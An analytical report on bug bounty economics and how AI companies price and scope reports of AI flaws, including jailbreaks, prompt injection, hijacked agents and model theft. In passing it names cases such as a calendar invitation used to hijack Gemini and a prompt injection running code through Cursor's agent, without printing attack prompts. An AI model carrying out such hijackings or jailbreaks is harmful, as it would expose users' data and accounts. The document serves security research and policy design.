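Criminals and governments also buy flaws, and a few of their prices have been reported. Financial Cryptography quotes a researcher at the security company Kaspersky as saying Russian groups sold an attack on Windows for $4,000 in December 2005. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) found prices between $150 and $8,000 in one Russian criminal market, equal to or above those in comparable legal markets. Redmond Magazine's *Researchers Seek Cash for Software Flaws* (2007) reports that a researcher named Miller sold a flaw to the government for $50,000.

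These prices are old and concern conventional software, so they are a poor guide to what a working jailbreak would sell for today. A seller can also earn more than these prices suggest, because several criminals can buy the same attack. For example, ten sales at $4,000 would bring in $40,000.

A company does not always have to match the highest bid, because selling to criminals carries legal risks and even a legal sale can be hard work. Miller had trouble finding buyers, and once the vendor fixed the flaw before he could complete a sale. He decided the business wasn't worth the effort.

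Even after the highest bidder pays for an attack, the finder still knows how to carry it out. Ozment warns that someone could report a flaw, collect the reward and then sell it to criminals to use until the patch arrives. GitLab's customers could install a patch after 22 days, but a jailbreak that the developer can only partly block might keep its resale value for much longer, which makes a high reward less effective at keeping it from criminals.

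HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* models the market for flaws still unknown to vendors and concludes that price alone does not control it. Paying for better discovery tools reduces attackers' stock of these flaws more efficiently than bounties do, though bounties remain useful, especially for less mature software. HackerOne sells bounty programmes, so it had little commercial reason to understate their value.

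### Predictions that data can test

The simplest prediction is that higher rewards bring in more valid reports. Researchers can test this by comparing reports before and after Google's large reward increase in July 2024. They can express the response as a supply elasticity, the percentage change in valid reports when rewards rise by 1%. The models also predict that bug hunters will leave programmes where duplicate reports become more common.

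A company could test the value of reputation by running two similar programmes with the same rewards and letting researchers publish their findings in only one. If recognition substitutes for money, the programme that allows publication should attract more good reports. Companies could also test whether they are underpaying for attacks that work on many models by setting up a shared fund with a larger reward. If they are, the fund should receive attacks of this kind that no member had received alone.

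The best reward size is much harder to check, because companies do not know how many attackers are searching or how likely those attackers are to exploit a given flaw. In the earlier example, a company that estimated the chance of exploitation at 3% instead of 10% would value the same report at $25,000 instead of $200,000.

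## Data on what higher rewards buy and what AI-written reports cost

A simple test of a bug bounty is whether it costs less than employing people to do the same work. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) made this comparison for the Chrome and Firefox browsers in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*. Over three years, Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. These made up 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

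Chrome's bug bounty program cost $485 a day and Firefox's cost $658, according to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*. One developer on a browser's security team would have cost about $500 a day. For roughly that price, Google paid for reports of 371 flaws in released versions of Chrome, while its most productive in-house researcher found 263.

This comparison makes bounties look cheaper than they are because it seems to count only the rewards. Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 per flaw, and 190 payments of $3,000 come to exactly $570,000, which leaves nothing for the staff who checked the reports. Bounties are also cheap partly because people who search and find nothing are not paid. Most people who earned a reward from either programme earned only one. Google and Mozilla each hired at least three of the most successful participants.

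Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, cite a later analysis of public programmes on HackerOne and its rival Bugcrowd. The average programme spent $85,000 a year and uncovered 156 flaws, or about $545 each. This analysis also left out the platforms' fees and the cost of sorting reports.

### Older programmes and new people

Bug bounty programmes usually find fewer bugs as they age. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* examined 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries peaked within weeks of launch, then declined roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, a programme finds about 40% as many bugs in its tenth week as in its first, and about 16% as many in its hundredth.

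Individual bug hunters stop finding flaws sooner than programmes stop receiving them. Within one programme, a hunter's total reward grew as k^1.40, where k is the number of flaws found, but the chance of finding k flaws fell as k^−1.85. The expected payoff is the product of the two, so it falls as k^−0.45 and at ten flaws is about 35% of its level at one. Across all programmes, the same calculation gives an expected payoff that rises slowly, as k^0.19. Hunters therefore do better by moving between programmes than by staying with one.

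Programmes with twice as many participants yielded slightly more than twice as many flaws. The study therefore recommends recruiting people who have never tried a programme over working harder to keep those who have already done well. The evidence is only a correlation, and software with many flaws may also attract more people.

Sridhar and Ng also found that programmes receive fewer valid reports as they age. Programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.6 fewer a month than those at the 25th, a large difference when the median programme received four. The two studies had different results on competition between programmes. In the data from the 35 programmes, existing programmes received at least one fewer report a month for each new launch on HackerOne. Sridhar and Ng used more data, including private programmes, and found no statistically significant effect.

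### Two estimates of what higher pay buys

Sridhar and Ng also made the first academic estimate of supply elasticity, or how much the number of valid reports changes with pay. They used more than 3,800 monthly observations of HackerOne programmes from August 2014 to January 2020. Ng worked at HackerOne, which supplied the data.

Sridhar and Ng related the number of valid reports a programme received in a month to the logarithm of its average reward, controlling for factors such as its age, its industry and how quickly it resolved reports. The coefficient on the reward in their main regression was 0.79, so doubling the average reward was associated with about half an extra report a month. For a programme receiving four reports a month, that is an elasticity of about 0.2. Other versions of the regression gave lower values, so they report a range of 0.1 to 0.2. They conclude that bug hunters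 care mostly about things other than money, such as experience and reputation, which helps companies that cannot pay much.

They think their estimate is probably too low because their data did not include the severity of each flaw. Severe flaws are rarer and earn more, so a month in which a programme received a single report, of a severe flaw, would look like a month in which high pay attracted few reports.

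In July 2024, Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for its least important systems almost unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, by researchers at Google, compares the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. The table gives the results. The top-tier counts and reward change are calculated from the study's other figures.

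| Kind of flaw | Finds per month before | Finds per month after | Rise in average reward paid | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Flaws in top-tier systems | About 0.3 | About 3.3 | About 125% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

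The estimate of top-tier elasticity is so imprecise because Google had received reports of only about six top-tier flaws in the earlier 18 months. But even the low end of the interval is more than ten times Sridhar and Ng's estimate for all flaws.

Two other Google programmes, whose published rewards did not change, had no significant change in finds, which supports the view that the higher rewards caused the increase in top-tier finds. But the average payment in those two programmes still rose by 76%, perhaps because people reported more serious flaws. The elasticities use average payments, so they partly reflect what people found as well as what Google offered. The evidence for an increase in total finds is weaker than the evidence for an increase in top-tier finds. When the Google team excluded flaws in its cloud products, which had moved to a separate programme in October 2024, the overall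 increase disappeared but the increase in high-value finds remained.

The higher rewards attracted a small group of unusually productive newcomers but did not increase the number of newcomers each month. Existing participants turned to more valuable targets, and the share of flaws in ordinary Google applications fell by about half. The Google team suggests that most participants are "incidental" researchers, who report a flaw they happen to notice and need only enough money to make writing it up worthwhile. Professionals, for whom rewards are a major source of income, choose targets based on pay.

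This explains how both studies can be right. For all flaws together, Google's elasticity of 0.21 is almost the same as Sridhar and Ng's. A count of reports gives a $100 flaw the same weight as a $100,000 one, and most reports are minor, so a strong response among a few professionals hardly changes the total. HackerOne staff had similarly told Sridhar and Ng that newcomers respond least to pay and the best hackers respond more.

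Google's monthly bill, estimated by multiplying finds by average payments, rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, or about $11,500 for each additional flaw. If only the three additional top-tier flaws mattered, each cost almost $50,000. That may still be a good price for a flaw that could affect Google's users worldwide, but a company with less to lose might do better to raise rewards for only a few targets.

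### How far the results apply to AI flaws

The clearest lesson for AI companies is to raise rewards most for the results they most want, as Google did for its most important systems. These results might be new jailbreak methods or control of an agent that can move money.

The size of the response is much harder to generalize to AI systems. Google could draw on professionals who already had the skills to find serious flaws in web software. Fewer people may be able to attack AI agents, as Gray Swan's chief executive believes, and others cannot learn to do it quickly, even for a higher reward. In the short term, raising rewards may mostly move the same people from one AI company's programme to another's.

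The decline in finds after launch could also differ between AI systems and ordinary software. In ordinary software, finds become rarer partly because developers remove the flaws. If a developer can only partly block a model's jailbreaks, valid reports might keep arriving for years, and the programme would look successful even though attackers were no worse off. Developers also replace models every few months, and each new model could bring another burst of finds.

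In 2025 Google added AI products to one of the programmes whose rewards had not changed, and reports of exceptional quality increased there, mostly because of the new products. Adding targets may therefore attract good reports without higher pay. However, the cause is uncertain, because AI tools were also spreading among bug hunters that year and other companies were opening AI bounties.

Neither elasticity measures how much harm a reward prevents. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chrome and Firefox, argues that a report's value also depends on whether attackers would have found the flaw before the company's own staff could patch it. Attackers, staff and outside hunters tend to find different flaws. Bounties can therefore uncover flaws that staff would miss, but companies may also pay for some that no attacker would have used.

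### What HackerOne's counts mean

HackerOne's figures suggest that reports of AI flaws have grown quickly. HackerOne (2025) announced that valid AI reports had risen by 210% in a year and valid reports of prompt injection by 540%. It had 1,121 programmes with AI in scope, 270% more than the year before. In HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), which covers July 2024 to June 2025, 65% of the increase in AI reports concerned security, such as prompt injection, and 35% concerned safety, such as unethical use. Total rewards for valid AI reports rose by 339%.

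HackerOne sells bounty programmes and AI red teaming, so it benefits if customers think these flaws are spreading. It also published percentages without the number of AI reports, so a 540% increase could be a rise from 10 reports to 64 or from 1,000 to 6,400.

The number of AI reports grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of programmes that could receive them grew to 3.7 times, so reports per programme fell by about 16%. The growth in reports could therefore have come entirely from more companies asking for them. Total rewards grew faster than reports, which implies that the average payment for a valid AI report rose by about 42%.

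The next year's figures suggest that the growth nearly stopped. According to HackerOne (2026), valid AI reports rose 222% over two years. If it counted them the same way both times, they rose only about 4% in the second year.

### The flood of AI-written reports

These counts cover only valid reports, but companies must also handle invalid ones. By 2025, people were using language models to write what developers call "slop", long and convincing reports of flaws that did not exist. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* cites a 334% increase in Bugcrowd's queue over three weeks.

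AI-written reports cost almost nothing to produce, but someone has to check them. If checking a report costs $100 and 5% of reports are valid, checking costs $2,000 for each valid one, nearly twice HackerOne's average reward of $1,090. At that rate, checking would have added about $1 million to the $580,000 that Google paid for the 501 Chrome flaws.

The best-known bug bounty to close because of AI-written reports was for curl, a free data-transfer tool that many other products include. According to LWN, curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, tried several ways to deter such reports. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day with new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. He announced the end of the bounty in January 2026, and it closed at the start of February.

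Larger companies changed their programmes too. In May 2026 GitHub began requiring a working demonstration of each reported flaw and enforcing its bounty programme's scope more strictly, and it restructured the bounty in July. In October Google paused accepting reports on its open-source products.

Closing the bounty did not reduce the number of reports curl received. The project moved its reporting to GitHub, decided that this was a mistake and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*). After that, reports became more numerous and better, according to Stenberg (2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to figures from Stenberg quoted by Willison (2026, *The pressure*). Curl confirmed 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's summary of Stenberg's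 post (2026, *High-Quality Chaos*).

Ending payments may have driven away people who submitted slop in the hope of being paid. But AI tools were improving at the same time, and maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend in a poll Stenberg ran. Better tools therefore probably explain much of the improvement, and curl might have received better reports even if it had kept paying.

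A project can spend more on sorting reports even when a larger share of them are valid. Suppose it goes from 100 reports a year, 5% of them valid, to 400 reports, 15% of them valid. If each report costs $100 to sort, the cost per valid report falls from $2,000 to $667, but the annual total rises from $10,000 to $40,000. The project also has 60 flaws to fix instead of five.

By autumn, curl's maintainers were struggling with this second problem. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that slop had practically disappeared since spring. But he adds that every one of the hundreds of reports in recent months had involved AI, and that the key maintainers were close to their limits. From 26 October, curl told people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that more volunteers could help assess and fix them. This gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws, which Stenberg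 accepts because more serious ones stay private.

### Who pays for barriers against spam

Platforms and companies have tried to reduce the flood of reports by making them harder to submit. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* examines whether this helps the companies it is supposed to protect. It extends the model by Gal-Or and colleagues, in which ethical hackers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws.

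The extended model adds a cost to the company for sorting reports and a cost to ethical hackers for taking part, such as a deposit, proof of identity or the time needed to build a demonstration. Attackers don't file reports, so they bear neither cost. When a platform raises the cost of taking part, some ethical hackers leave and attackers win more of the races. The company loses more to break-ins but has fewer reports to sort.

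In the main numerical example, a higher barrier cuts the number of expert hackers from about 26 to 9. If sorting is free, the barrier raises the company's total cost from 13.1 to 14.3, in the model's own units. If sorting costs 0.4 for each unit of search effort, the barrier lowers the total from 16.8 to 15.7. The break-even sorting cost is about 0.21. It is higher for companies that would lose more in a break-in, so barriers are more likely to harm them.

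A company might try to win the hackers back by paying more. In the example with a sorting cost of 0.2, its best response to the higher barrier is to raise the reward from 17.3 to 19.7. This keeps about 42% of the original hackers, while the old reward would have kept none. The company's total cost still rises, from 14.6 to 15.0. It now has to compensate hackers for the barrier as well as their search, so a crowd of any size costs more, and bringing everyone back would cost more than their finds are worth.

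The researchers also cite the low elasticity that Sridhar and Ng found as a reason companies cannot undo the damage with money. Google's results make this less certain. Higher rewards had a weak effect on the number of high- and critical-severity finds but a strong effect on finds in the top-tier systems, and those are the flaws a company would most want to keep buying.

A platform might not notice that the company had become less safe, because hackers' average earnings and success rates would improve. In the example, each remaining hacker's chance of finding a given flaw first rises from 1.7% to 2.3% because there is less competition.

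The researchers suggest a cautious check that a company can make from its own records. A barrier certainly helped if the money it saved exceeds the number of valid severe reports lost times the cost of a break-in. For instance, with savings of $300,000 in sorting and rewards and a break-in cost of $100,000, the company came out ahead if it lost fewer than three such reports. With three or more, the check is inconclusive, because attackers might never have found those flaws.

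The model's largest weakness is that it includes no worthless reports, so it leaves out the main benefit of barriers against spam. Its numbers are also illustrative, and the example's result can reverse if attackers have less to gain. The model therefore shows a drawback of barriers that companies could overlook, but not that existing barriers do more harm than good.

### Deposits, gates, private programmes and automated triage

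Deposits are meant to deter people who submit many poor reports. If submitting is free, someone with a 1% chance of a $1,000 reward gains an average of $10 per report. With a $20 deposit that the platform keeps after a failure, the same person loses an average of $9.80. Cantina, a bounty platform, keeps deposits for spam and careless AI reports but returns them when a rejected report was made in good faith. An honest hunter whose reports are valid half the time, and who loses the deposit on one in ten of the others, would pay an average of $1 per report. But deposits also deter people who have little money or no access to ordinary banking, and everyone must trust the platform to judge good faith fairly.

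Reputation gates use a hunter's record instead of money. Immunefi limits new accounts to one report a day until they have earned a reward, while the Node.js project on HackerOne blocks newcomers without a record. A daily limit does little harm to someone who has spent a month on one serious flaw, but a complete block shuts out skilled newcomers like those who contributed to Google's increase in high-value finds. Blocking newcomers also conflicts with the evidence from the 35 HackerOne programmes, in which each participant found only a limited number of flaws.

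Requiring a working demonstration is fairer to newcomers, but it can exclude real flaws. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked passwords and keys, reported private keys that anyone could have misused. The people sorting its reports demanded proof that would have required an actual attack, then closed the reports without payment. The requirement is also a weaker filter than it used to be, because Stenberg notes that producing a demonstration now takes only "a prompt or two".

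Private programmes accept reports only from people the company has invited. When Sridhar and Ng wrote, 79% of HackerOne's programmes were private. Public programmes attracted 3.5 times as many hackers but about ten times as many invalid reports. One of their regressions suggests that making a programme public brought only about one more valid report a month.

Suppose a private programme receives four valid and six invalid reports a month, and a public one receives five valid and 60 invalid. If each report costs $100 to sort, the private programme spends $1,000 a month and the public one $6,500, so the one additional valid report costs $5,500. That could be worthwhile for a serious flaw but not for a minor one. Invited groups also run out of ideas, so a private programme needs to add new members regularly.

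Of these measures, only automated triage can be adopted without requiring anything from bug hunters. Anthropic's *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude* reports that HackerOne's AI system cut the time to validate a report from 20 minutes to five. If the cost per report fell in proportion, from $100 to $25, and 5% of reports were valid, triage would cost $500 per valid report instead of $2,000. But the source is a marketing page, and the saving may not extend to difficult cases. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, security leaders said that validating a critical flaw took 30 hours on average.

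The friction model also supports precise filters, because a filter that removed only worthless reports would save money without driving anyone away. But a filter that wrongly rejects good reports is itself a barrier, because hunters will stop submitting work they expect it to reject. A company could estimate how often this happens by having people check a random sample of the rejected reports. Of the five measures, automated triage with such checks seems the best starting point. If the volume is still too high, the company could add limits on new accounts or refundable deposits.

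### When AI finds real flaws

AI tools now find enough real flaws that a company cannot reject every report written with them. HackerOne's 2025 report counts more than 560 valid reports from fully autonomous agents, about half of all those the agents submitted. The agents were best at finding simple, familiar flaws, and they accounted for less than 1% of the platform's valid reports that year.

Since then, AI tools have found more serious flaws. A researcher at Anthropic used the company's OSS-Scanner, an AI service that checks open-source software, to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. A malicious server could in principle have used it to run code on a user's machine, though Stenberg considers a successful attack unlikely.

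The same service's reports still take people a lot of work to sort. In November it sent curl 45 vulnerability reports in one email. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four, including one whose suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability being reported. At $100 a report, sorting them would have cost $900 per confirmed vulnerability. Curl had not paid for the scan, and most of the reports led to some improvement, but Stenberg wrote that the project might leave the service if its findings remained so trivial.

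OpenAI raised its bounty rewards in November 2026, and it also uses its own models and outside firms to look for flaws. It uses GPT-Red to attack its models before release, and an outside firm, Irregular, also tests them. OpenAI has also supported work on other people's software. According to a weekly email by Stenberg (2026), an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week in June examining curl in cooperation with OpenAI, presumably using its models. The engineer listed 22 issues, and by the end of the following week the curl project had confirmed one as a vulnerability.

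A company that can run such tools itself has little reason to pay outsiders to run them. Suppose a scan costs $5,000 in computing and staff time and finds 20 real flaws. Each flaw then costs $250 to find, less than a quarter of HackerOne's average reward. The company could scan before each release, fix what it finds and offer rewards only for what remains. Bounties would then turn up fewer flaws at a higher price each, so a fall in reports would not mean that the programme was failing.

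Internal scanning cannot fully replace bounties while outsiders have different ideas, different tools or a better model. Stenberg has noticed that as soon as curl announces a fix, people use their own AI tools to look for similar mistakes and gaps in the fix. A company with an AI product could also automate much of the checking of reports by running each reported prompt many times and counting how often it works. That would make slop about jailbreaks easier to reject than slop about ordinary code, but someone would still have to judge whether the answers were dangerous.

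Finding flaws more cheaply helps only if companies can fix them. HackerOne reports that the average time to resolve a flaw fell from 135 days to 62 over two years, yet the number of valid reports still open rose by 131%. HackerOne sells help with repairs, so it has a reason to emphasise the backlog, but curl's experience supports its point. For a company with such a backlog, hiring another engineer to fix flaws may improve security more than offering larger rewards for finding them.

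## Rules and prices in the published policies of AI bug bounties

Higher rewards bring in only reports of flaws that a company is willing to accept, and most AI companies do not tell researchers which AI flaws they accept. Piao and colleagues read the reporting policies of 264 AI vendors, from developers of large models to sellers of AI applications and data-science software. They found that 96 vendors (36%) gave outsiders no way to report a flaw. About 40% ran a paid bug bounty, and 16% accepted reports without paying. The other 21 vendors offered little more than a contact address.

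Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies, though 48% of the companies that develop models did. A company may still accept an AI flaw that its policy doesn't mention. The policy of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, doesn't mention AI flaws, but the company has patched one that let an attacker use prompt injection to run code through its agent.

Researchers facing such a policy have to guess which flaws the company will accept, so it must offer larger rewards to attract them. The researcher in the earlier example had a 2% chance of finding a flaw that would be paid for and needed a reward of $120,000. If that researcher expects the company to reject half of all AI flaws as out of scope, the chance falls to 1% and the necessary reward doubles to $240,000. Publishing a clear list of accepted flaws would cost the company far less than doubling the reward.

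Policies that mention AI also tend to be better in other ways. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of them offered safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within the rules, compared with 18% of the other policies. They were about twice as likely to specify how quickly the company would respond. Mentioning AI may not have caused these differences, because companies with experienced security teams probably wrote AI rules first.

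### Which AI flaws count

The table gives the number of times the policies accepted or excluded some common kinds of AI flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting round limits on what a user may do | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Poisoning training data | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
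| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false answers) | 1 | 6 |

Companies nearly always accept reports of flaws that break a familiar security rule, such as keeping one customer's data from another. They accept reports of attack techniques less consistently, and they most often refuse complaints about what a model says. A planted email that makes an assistant leak a user's files could fit the first row or the fifth, so a researcher would do well to describe the leak before the prompt that caused it.

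Eight vendors excluded some AI flaws because researchers could not show enough impact. Seven excluded flaws because they considered the behaviour normal for a language model. Five cited the difficulty of reproducing results, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not patch the flaw.

A few companies have paid people to find failures that most policies exclude. In 2021 Twitter ran a contest with prizes for finding bias in its image-cropping algorithm, an early attempt to use bounties for harms outside conventional security. More recently, Skyscanner, a travel search company, has given researchers an example query for testing its AI for bias.

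At least 20 companies revised their AI rules in 2024, and more than 15 did so in the first eight months of 2025, so some of these counts are probably out of date.

### How companies price AI flaws

Piao and colleagues found 33 bug bounties that published rewards for AI flaws. Twenty used the same reward scale for AI flaws as for conventional flaws of equal severity. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional ones, often because their operators treated their AI products as core assets. Four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the worst conventional flaw.

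Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of its assistant, pays different amounts for different kinds of flaw. For a critical flaw in a high-quality report, Microsoft lists $30,000 for code injection, $12,000 for information disclosure and $8,000 for "inference manipulation", its term for tampering with a model's responses. If a report qualifies for more than one award, Microsoft pays only the highest. A prompt injection could therefore earn $8,000 if it only distorts an answer, and much more if the researcher shows that it can run code.

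Payment also depends on the quality of the report. Microsoft pays $30,000 for a high-quality report of critical code injection, $20,000 for a medium-quality one and $10,000 for a low-quality one. This gives researchers a reason to write clear, reproducible reports, which save time in triage.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace product in which Aim Security found EchoLeak, had a separate programme from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in a Microsoft hacking event. Microsoft listed the same top reward of $30,000, but only $8,000 for critical information disclosure. If Microsoft classified a flaw like EchoLeak that way, its finder would receive less than for the same kind of flaw in the consumer product, even though a workplace assistant can reach a whole company's documents. Microsoft says reports outside one programme's scope may still qualify under its general award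 policy.

Google bases its rewards for AI flaws on what the attack does and which product it affects. SecurityWeek reports that Google's October 2025 AI programme pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 in a standard one. Stealing sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the full list of attacks Google accepts. One example is a calendar invitation that makes the victim's assistant do something unintended, which is how Nassi and colleagues hijacked Gemini.

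Some of these prices bear little relation to the possible loss. Google accepts reports of attacks that extract a model's complete, confidential parameters, but pays at most $5,000 for model theft, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. A competitor or foreign government would value those parameters at far more. Google may expect a serious theft to involve a conventional security flaw that qualifies for a larger reward, but a researcher going by the listed prices would have little reason to work on model theft.

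### The main programmes compared

Most entries in the next table come from the companies' own rules. The rewards for OpenAI's security programme come from *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), and its exclusions come from the rules OpenAI published in 2024. The reward for OpenAI's safety programme comes from SecurityWeek, because the company's announcement gives no amounts. Google's rewards also come from press reports.

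| Programme | Pays for | Does not pay for | Proof required | Top reward | Access and secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Security flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Jailbreaks, hallucinations | A verifiable effect on security | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Public; researchers need permission to publish |
| OpenAI safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, evasion of account bans | Jailbreaks | A hijacking must work at least half the time | $7,500 | Public |
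| OpenAI biology | Universal jailbreaks | Jailbreaks on other subjects | Answers to a fixed set of biology questions | $50,000 | Accepted applicants; non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic model safety | New universal jailbreaks | Conventional flaws, which go to a separate channel | Detailed answers to a fixed set of biology questions | $35,000 | Accepted applicants; non-disclosure agreement |
| Google AI | Hijackings, data theft, model theft | Jailbreaks, hallucinations | Harm to security or a demonstrated abuse | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Public |
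| Microsoft Copilot | Security flaws in the consumer assistant | Injections that affect only the attacker, leaked system prompts, false or offensive answers | The flaw works on the latest version; the report includes the conversation's ID | $30,000 | Public; researchers coordinate publication with Microsoft |

Reports seem to disagree about whether Google's AI bug bounty covers prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists prompt injections among the exclusions, while other accounts list attacks that depend on them among the accepted flaws. Google probably pays for a prompt injection only when it does damage. Microsoft's rules make this distinction explicitly.

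The jailbreak programmes are much more secretive than the others. Anthropic lets participants say that its programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to describe the classifiers, name another participant or publish a jailbreak, even one the company has fixed. In its 2024 security rules, by contrast, OpenAI said it aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of receiving a report. Secrecy is easier to justify for a jailbreak, because a published one may still work on a competitor's model.

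Piao and colleagues count Meta and Mozilla among the nine vendors that do most to encourage AI reports. Meta excludes some flaws because researchers "cannot consistently" reproduce them, and one of its listed reasons for reducing a reward is that the affected material could be scraped anyway. Mozilla also runs 0DIN, a bounty program that pays for reports of flaws in other companies' models. Such a program can pay for a jailbreak that the model's developer excludes from its own bounty, but it depends on the developer to fix the model.

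### How OpenAI's rules changed

OpenAI's programmes have changed more than most. The company opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, offering $200 for minor flaws and up to $20,000 for exceptional ones, and excluded jailbreaks from the start. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

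OpenAI's 2024 rules repeated that explanation between two capitalized warnings to stop and read. They excluded reports of getting a model to say bad things, explain how to do bad things or write malicious code. OpenAI asked researchers to send such reports through a separate form and offered no reward for them, but still promised the researchers safe harbour.

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reports that the company raised its top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. The larger sum was for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings", so the increase made little difference to people reporting ordinary bugs.

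A year later, OpenAI announced the public safety programme for flaws that could cause harm without meeting its definition of a security vulnerability. The programme accepts reports of hijacked agents, outputs that reveal proprietary information about how a model reasons, and ways to evade a ban or get past the checks that detect automated accounts. OpenAI may also pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm, if the researcher can identify "actionable, discrete remediation steps", a condition that reflects the company's objection from 2023.

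OpenAI created a separate programme for jailbreaks that could cause mass harm. In April 2026 it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's biology safeguards. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6, and made the programme permanent. The increase came 18 days before testing on GPT-5.5 was due to end, and OpenAI did not mention a winner in its announcement. If nobody had won, the increase resembles the rising reward that Schechter proposed, but OpenAI may simply have decided that such a jailbreak had become more dangerous.

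The latest change, in November 2026, concerned conventional security. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base reward of $30,000, and an exceptional one still earns up to $100,000. High-quality reports multiply the base reward, and a loyalty scheme with five levels adds more for regular contributors.

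Loyalty bonuses are a questionable use of the money, because the HackerOne data suggested that recruiting new people works better than keeping regular contributors. OpenAI's plan to fund short campaigns on newly launched features looks better supported, since bug discoveries peak soon after a launch.

### The dispute over jailbreaks

Companies that exclude jailbreaks often say jailbreaks are too hard to count. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google says that it could not easily write a rule for recognising duplicates, and that the number of jailbreaks may be infinite.

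The programmes that do pay for jailbreaks avoid much of this problem by accepting only universal ones. Anthropic also requires the method to be new, so a reworded version of a known prompt should earn nothing. The company still decides at its own discretion what counts as new.

Microsoft does not normally pay for reports of a kind of flaw if it is already looking for a broad fix. This keeps the company from paying many times for one weakness, but researchers may learn this only when Microsoft rejects their reports.

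Google and OpenAI also doubt that they can fix jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues quote Google as saying that complete mitigation "may be completely infeasible", and the proofs and experiments described earlier give this view some support. Similarly, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* state that Google does not want to disable a useful, ordinary product feature because someone can abuse it, so it looks for protections that limit abuse on a large scale.

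But developers cannot fully fix prompt injection either, and the policies accepted it ten times and excluded it only four times. So being hard to fix cannot be the only reason jailbreaks are excluded. A company can also learn from a flaw it cannot eliminate, as Anthropic did when it redesigned its classifiers.

The better reason to exclude jailbreaks is that users produce the bad content in their own sessions, which is why Google (2023) excluded them but accepted hidden injections that change a victim's account. This rule is sensible for the many jailbreaks that yield nothing dangerous, because paying for those reports would fill the queue with outputs that harmed nobody.

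The claim that a jailbreak affects only its user is a poor reason to exclude help with a weapon or a cyberattack, since the eventual victims are outside the conversation. An Effective Altruism Forum post argues that Google should pay for jailbreaks that reveal dangerous information, and OpenAI's prices support that argument. OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak, more than six times the reported maximum for hijacking someone's agent. The company evidently considers some jailbreaks worth paying for, even though it cannot fix them as it would fix a coding mistake.

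The current jailbreak programmes may also be too narrow in the subjects they cover. Both cover only biology, whereas Anthropic's 2024 programme, according to the same post, also paid for jailbreaks that produced help with cyberattacks. Newer models can break into much harder simulated networks than the models of 2024 could, so cyberattacks seem a bad subject to leave without a standing reward. Anthropic's occasional targeted programmes could fill the gap for a time.

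Some jailbreaks also earn no bounty because two companies share responsibility for the product. Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. But OpenAI's security and safety programmes both exclude jailbreaks, so someone who jailbreaks an OpenAI model to make Copilot write malicious code might get no bounty from either company. Piao and colleagues recommend that businesses building on another company's model either forward relevant reports to its developer or tell researchers which model they use and where to report its flaws.

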